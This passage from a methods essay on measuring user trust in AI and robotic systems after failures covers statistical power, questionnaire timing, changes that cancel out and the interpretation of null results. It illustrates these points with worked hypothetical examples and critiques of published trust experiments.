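| Average over the five trials after one failure | 7 | 185 |
| Lag 1 alone | 18 | 110 |

The five-trial average needs more people than lag 1 because it includes trials on which little of the effect remains. It is still a sensible choice if the experimenter does not know how quickly the effect will fade and chooses the average before seeing the data. The figure for lag 1 assumes that everyone has a usable trial at that lag. If only people who at first disagree with the system count, and they are a third of the sample, the study needs about 330 people per group.

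Even if an analyst could adjust for every stable difference in how much people rely on the system, chance variation over 40 trials would leave the session average with an SD of about 7 points. Detecting the effect of one failure would still take about 1,000 people per group.

### A questionnaire after the effect has ended

A closing questionnaire measures trust at a single moment, so its result depends on how long ago the failure happened. Suppose a failure lowers trust by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and the effect has a half-life of three trials. About 3 points of the drop would remain after two trials, but only a hundredth of a point after 27. An experimenter can check for this problem by showing some participants the same failure just before the questionnaire. If only those participants report lower trust, the effect on the others probably faded before they answered.

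*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to this test. In it, 364 participants played a military operator or a social media moderator and watched an AI classify 14 images. The AI made at most one mistake, always a false alarm about something harmless. Depending on the group, the mistake came on the first image, on the last, at a random point or not at all. The mistake was either severe or mild, as rated by a separate group of 117 people. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

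Average trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. Severity had a larger effect, which these averages don't show. After an error on the last image, trust was 2.72 if the error was severe and 3.35 if it was mild. In the military version, people who saw a severe error on the last image trusted the AI 0.85 points less than people who saw no error (p < .001).

Freel and colleagues conclude that people are more forgiving of late, severe errors in social media moderation, where trust did not drop significantly, than in the military setting. The evidence for that contrast is weak. Trust in the moderation setting was 0.55 points lower after such an error than without one, and the difference missed significance (p = .34) only after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment's 16 groups form 120 pairs, and if the correction covered all of them, as the published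 values suggest, the uncorrected p-value was about .003. The military drop was 0.30 points larger, but we estimate that the 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, which includes zero.

Some participants described their trust recovering. One who saw a severe error on the first image in the social media version wrote, "It went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Such comments fit a fading effect, but the ratings can't confirm it because each participant gave only one. The design also can't separate the effect of an error's position from that of its recency, because participants rated their trust 13 images after an early error but immediately after a late one. Showing the late group 13 more images before the questionnaire would make the delay equal.

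Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this by ending a sequence with the system performing well. Anyone comparing closing scores from two product trials should therefore check what participants saw last.

Mesters's *When the AI is wrong* describes the Berlin student project in which late errors lowered questionnaire trust more than early ones, but weight of advice did not differ significantly. The analysis covered 197 people, who imagined working in a chemical plant and estimated how much of an image was orange, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation, which was wrong one time in ten.

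Few people may have noticed the errors, but averaging weight of advice over the whole session could also produce this result, because the average includes both groups' reactions whenever the error happened. In the invented series, an early failure lowers reliance by 35 points, summed across trials, and a failure with two trials left lowers it by 28. Over 40 trials, that 7-point difference changes the average by less than 0.2 points, so the two groups would look almost identical even if everybody had reacted strongly.

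### Two scores that disagree about timing

The two older robot experiments that disagreed about early and late failures had the same problem. In the first, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), a robot became unreliable at different points in a run. The drops in reliability affected people's trust, their ratings of their own performance, and when and how often they switched between levels of autonomy. According to Ebinger and colleagues, a questionnaire after the run showed lower trust when the robot had failed late. The researchers attributed this to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events more weight.

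In 2013, Desai and several of the same colleagues reported the opposite in *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*, where early failures appeared to do more harm. This time they also tracked trust during each run and calculated the area under the resulting curve, which adds up trust over time. Yanco, one of the researchers, argues in her slides *Designing Robots for Humans* that questionnaires after a run can mask such effects because people give extra weight to what happened first or last. The two experiments she summarises had only 12 and 16 participants.

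Ebinger and colleagues point out that the total is biased too, because it leaves out part of the loss after a late failure. The table shows how large this bias can be in a hypothetical 40-trial session where a failure lowers reliance by 18 points at lag 1 and the effect has a half-life of ten trials. The example assumes that people react the same way whenever the failure occurs.

| Score | Failure on trial 5 | Failure on trial 35 |
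|---|---|---|
| Drop at lag 1 | 18 points | 18 points |
| Total loss by the end of trial 40 | 245 points | 79 points |
| Drop in the session average | 6.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Drop remaining on trial 40 | 1.7 points | 13.6 points |

The early failure is three times as harmful when measured by the total, but the late one is eight times as harmful when measured by the level on trial 40. The same arithmetic applies to trust ratings, so both of Desai's results could be accurate even if timing made no difference to how people reacted. If switching from one score to the other reverses which failure looks worse, scoring is a likely cause. Ebinger and colleagues found no clear effect of timing when they compared the initial drops at equal lags.

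### Passes and failures that cancel

Trust can also rise and fall a lot but end near where it started, so comparing only the first and last ratings can miss large changes. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, average trust fell about 4 points overall, from 65.3 to 61.0. In between, it dropped by around 20 points twice, and it recovered to 65.6 after the robot apologised, with a sad face, for its first failure.

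Averaging across different events can also hide changes in trust. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people could move a trust slider at any time while a robot put objects away. One version of the robot always placed them correctly, and the other misplaced half of them. When people moved the slider, they raised it by an average of 16.3 points for the reliable version and lowered it by an average of 14.7 for the unreliable one. But the average change across all 556 adjustments was −0.6 points.

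An analyst can check whether changes in trust cancel out by averaging the changes after passes and after failures separately. If the two averages have opposite signs and the overall average is near zero, trust did change after the outcomes. Prompting people for ratings often helps, because people who choose when to rate may wait until they have seen several outcomes. In the slider experiment, each trial had four grasps, and most ratings came during the last one.

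### People who move in opposite directions

An average can also hide differences between people. If half of the users lower their trust by 10 points after a failure and the other half raise it by 10, the average does not change. But their changes would vary more than those of people who saw no failure. Looking for subgroups after seeing the data is riskier than comparing this variation, because some subgroups will differ by chance.

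*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports an experiment on logic questions in which changes seemed to cancel in this way. The 249 participants answered two sets of six questions in two steps, with an AI that was right on four questions in each set. Between the sets, about half of the participants had a tutorial of four more questions, with the correct answers revealed and an explanation whenever the participant had chosen wrongly. The AI was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions.

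Trust scores on the questionnaire hardly changed, going from 2.996 before the tutorial to 3.016 after the second set, on a five-point scale (p = .95). Agreement and switching did not change significantly either. But people did become better or worse at relying on the AI at the right times, depending on how they had judged their own performance in the first set.

| Measure | Underestimated own score: before → after | Overestimated own score: before → after |
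|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with theirs | 47% → 48% | 31% → 36% |
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 68% → 45% | 24% → 36% |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 72% → 30% | 29% → 52% |

He and colleagues suggest that these opposite changes cancelled each other out, which would explain why the tutorial had no clear effect overall. The gains among people who had overestimated themselves did not pass the study's strict test for significance.

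Another possible explanation is regression to the mean. The researchers grouped people by comparing their estimated and actual scores on only six questions. People who had been lucky in the first set were more likely to count as underestimating themselves, and we would expect them to do worse in the second set with or without a tutorial. The reverse holds for people who had been unlucky. A comparison with people who misjudged themselves in the same ways but had no tutorial would show how much of the change was due to luck, but the published before-and-after analysis covers only people who had the tutorial.

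The unchanged trust score is hard to interpret for two other reasons. The tutorial contained two passes and two failures, so their effects may have cancelled out. People also answered six more questions before the second questionnaire. They got no feedback on these, so they saw no new successes, but they had time to forget the failures or stop worrying about them.

### Questions broader than the next decision

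A trust questionnaire may cover much more than whether to follow the system's next answer. The Trust in Automation questionnaire, which both He studies used in part, has separate scales for reliability and competence, how understandable and predictable the system is, familiarity, the developers' intentions, a person's general tendency to trust, and trust itself. A wrong answer gives users little reason to revise their opinion of the developers' intentions. If a failure lowers the scores on three of 12 items by 0.4 points each and doesn't change the rest, the average falls by only 0.1 points.

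People may also base their trust scores partly on their own performance. Desai and colleagues found that participants' trust was more closely tied to their own actions than to the robot's. A driver who steered well despite a robot's mistakes might therefore still give it a good score at the end.

To detect such a change, researchers can report the scales separately and add a narrow question, such as how likely the next answer is to be correct. If the existing questions are too broad to register the change, answers to the narrow question should shift while answers to the broad ones stay the same.

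*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) partly tested this explanation with a debugging exercise. Its 234 participants tried to identify fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI that was right on eight of every ten reviews. Between two sets of ten reviews, 177 of the participants worked through eight examples, marking whether the advice was correct and adjusting the words the AI had highlighted as evidence. They then learned whether the advice had been right, which it was in half of the examples. The other 57 saw the same examples without the exercise or feedback.

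After the second set, trust was slightly lower on all four repeated scales, but none of the changes was significant. Even the scale on reliability and competence barely changed, so broad wording cannot be the whole explanation. The failures may not have surprised participants. They already thought the AI was right on only about six reviews in ten, so four errors in eight examples was close to what they expected. They also judged ten more reviews before the second questionnaire, which gave any brief reaction time to pass.

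After the exercise, people relied on the AI slightly less, switching to its answer in 28 per cent of disagreements, down from 34 per cent, and their accuracy fell from 67 to 63 per cent. He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early discouraged people from relying on it. But the changes did not differ significantly across the four groups, one of which did not do the exercise. The second set of reviews or fatigue might have lowered reliance anyway.

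### When a local effect reaches the total

Local effects can show up in an overall score if failures are frequent. Suppose the system fails on every fifth trial, starting with the first, and each failure has the invented effects. Eight failures in 40 trials would lower average reliance by 7 points, which researchers could detect with about 70 people per group. In Yang and colleagues' memory experiment, the aids that failed more often had clearly lower ratings after trial 40. Such a difference can't be attributed to brief reactions alone, because people also have good reason to expect less of a system that keeps failing.

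When failures come close together, one may also affect how people react to the next. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, trust after a robot's failure depended on how severe the preceding failure had been (p < .05), even after the researchers adjusted for trust just before the new failure. They found no such carry-over in ratings of the robot's intelligence (p = .46), though that doesn't establish that the two ratings differ in this respect. Adding up the effects of single failures could therefore give the wrong total.

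A lasting change in conditions is easier to see in an average trust score. Ebinger and colleagues averaged the eight trust ratings from each drive and got 5.72 out of 7 for a calm, sunny drive and 3.77 for the next, when the car drifted towards the lane marking four times in heavy rain and drivers believed that half of their pay was at stake. We can't tell how much of the difference came from the drifting, but the conditions lasted long enough to lower the average.

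Slow recovery has a similar effect. In the timing table, the failure on trial 5 causes a drop in trust with a half-life of ten trials, which lowers the session average by 6.1 points. A study with about 95 people per group could detect that difference.

A few users may also stop using the system altogether. Suppose a user relies on an AI only while she thinks it is right at least 75 per cent of the time. Her estimate starts at 90 per cent, and she updates it by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2, so one failure lowers it to 72 per cent. If she then ignores the AI and never sees whether it was right, her estimate stays there, however well the AI performs. If she had seen one more correct answer, her estimate would have risen to 77.6 per cent and she would have gone back to using it. Operators in the pasteurisation plant who switched a pump to manual could have kept a low estimate for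 the same reason.

Even a small number of such users can lower average reliance more than everyone else's temporary reaction does. If 5 per cent of users stop following the advice after a failure on trial 13, and they would otherwise have followed it 70 per cent of the time, average reliance is 3.5 points lower on each of the remaining 27 trials. This lowers the session average by about 2.4 points, nearly three times the 0.875 points from the invented temporary effect. At later lags, the estimated effect would level off at −3.5 points instead of returning to zero, and a cluster of people would have stopped following the advice entirely.

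Many experiments cannot test whether people stay away from a system partly because they no longer see how well it performs, since these experiments show its advice on every trial whether or not participants want it. An experimenter could instead let participants switch the advice off. For a random half of them, the screen would still show what the system would have answered and whether it was right. If that half returns to the system more often than the other half, the lack of evidence was part of what kept people away.

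### What a null result rules out

Suppose an experimenter runs the 40-trial sequence with 100 people per group and finds exactly the same average reliance with and without a failure. With an SD of 15 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends about 4.2 points either side of zero. This rules out an 18-point drop lasting from trial 14 to the end, which would lower the average by about 12 points. The invented local effect would still be possible, and so would a 5-point drop over the same trials, which would lower the average by 3.4 points.

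An unchanged score on the closing questionnaire suggests that trust was about the same when people filled it in, with a precision that depends on the width of the confidence interval. The score provides little evidence about trust in the trials just after the failure. Dilution by later trials cannot explain every unchanged score, though. In the robo-advisor experiment, verification did not raise trust even though no series of later trials separated the information from the first rating.

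An experimenter can conclude that a failure had little immediate effect on trust only if the estimated change over the next few trials is close to zero and precise enough to rule out a meaningful drop. The experimenter also needs evidence that participants noticed the failure and that their trust ratings had room to fall.
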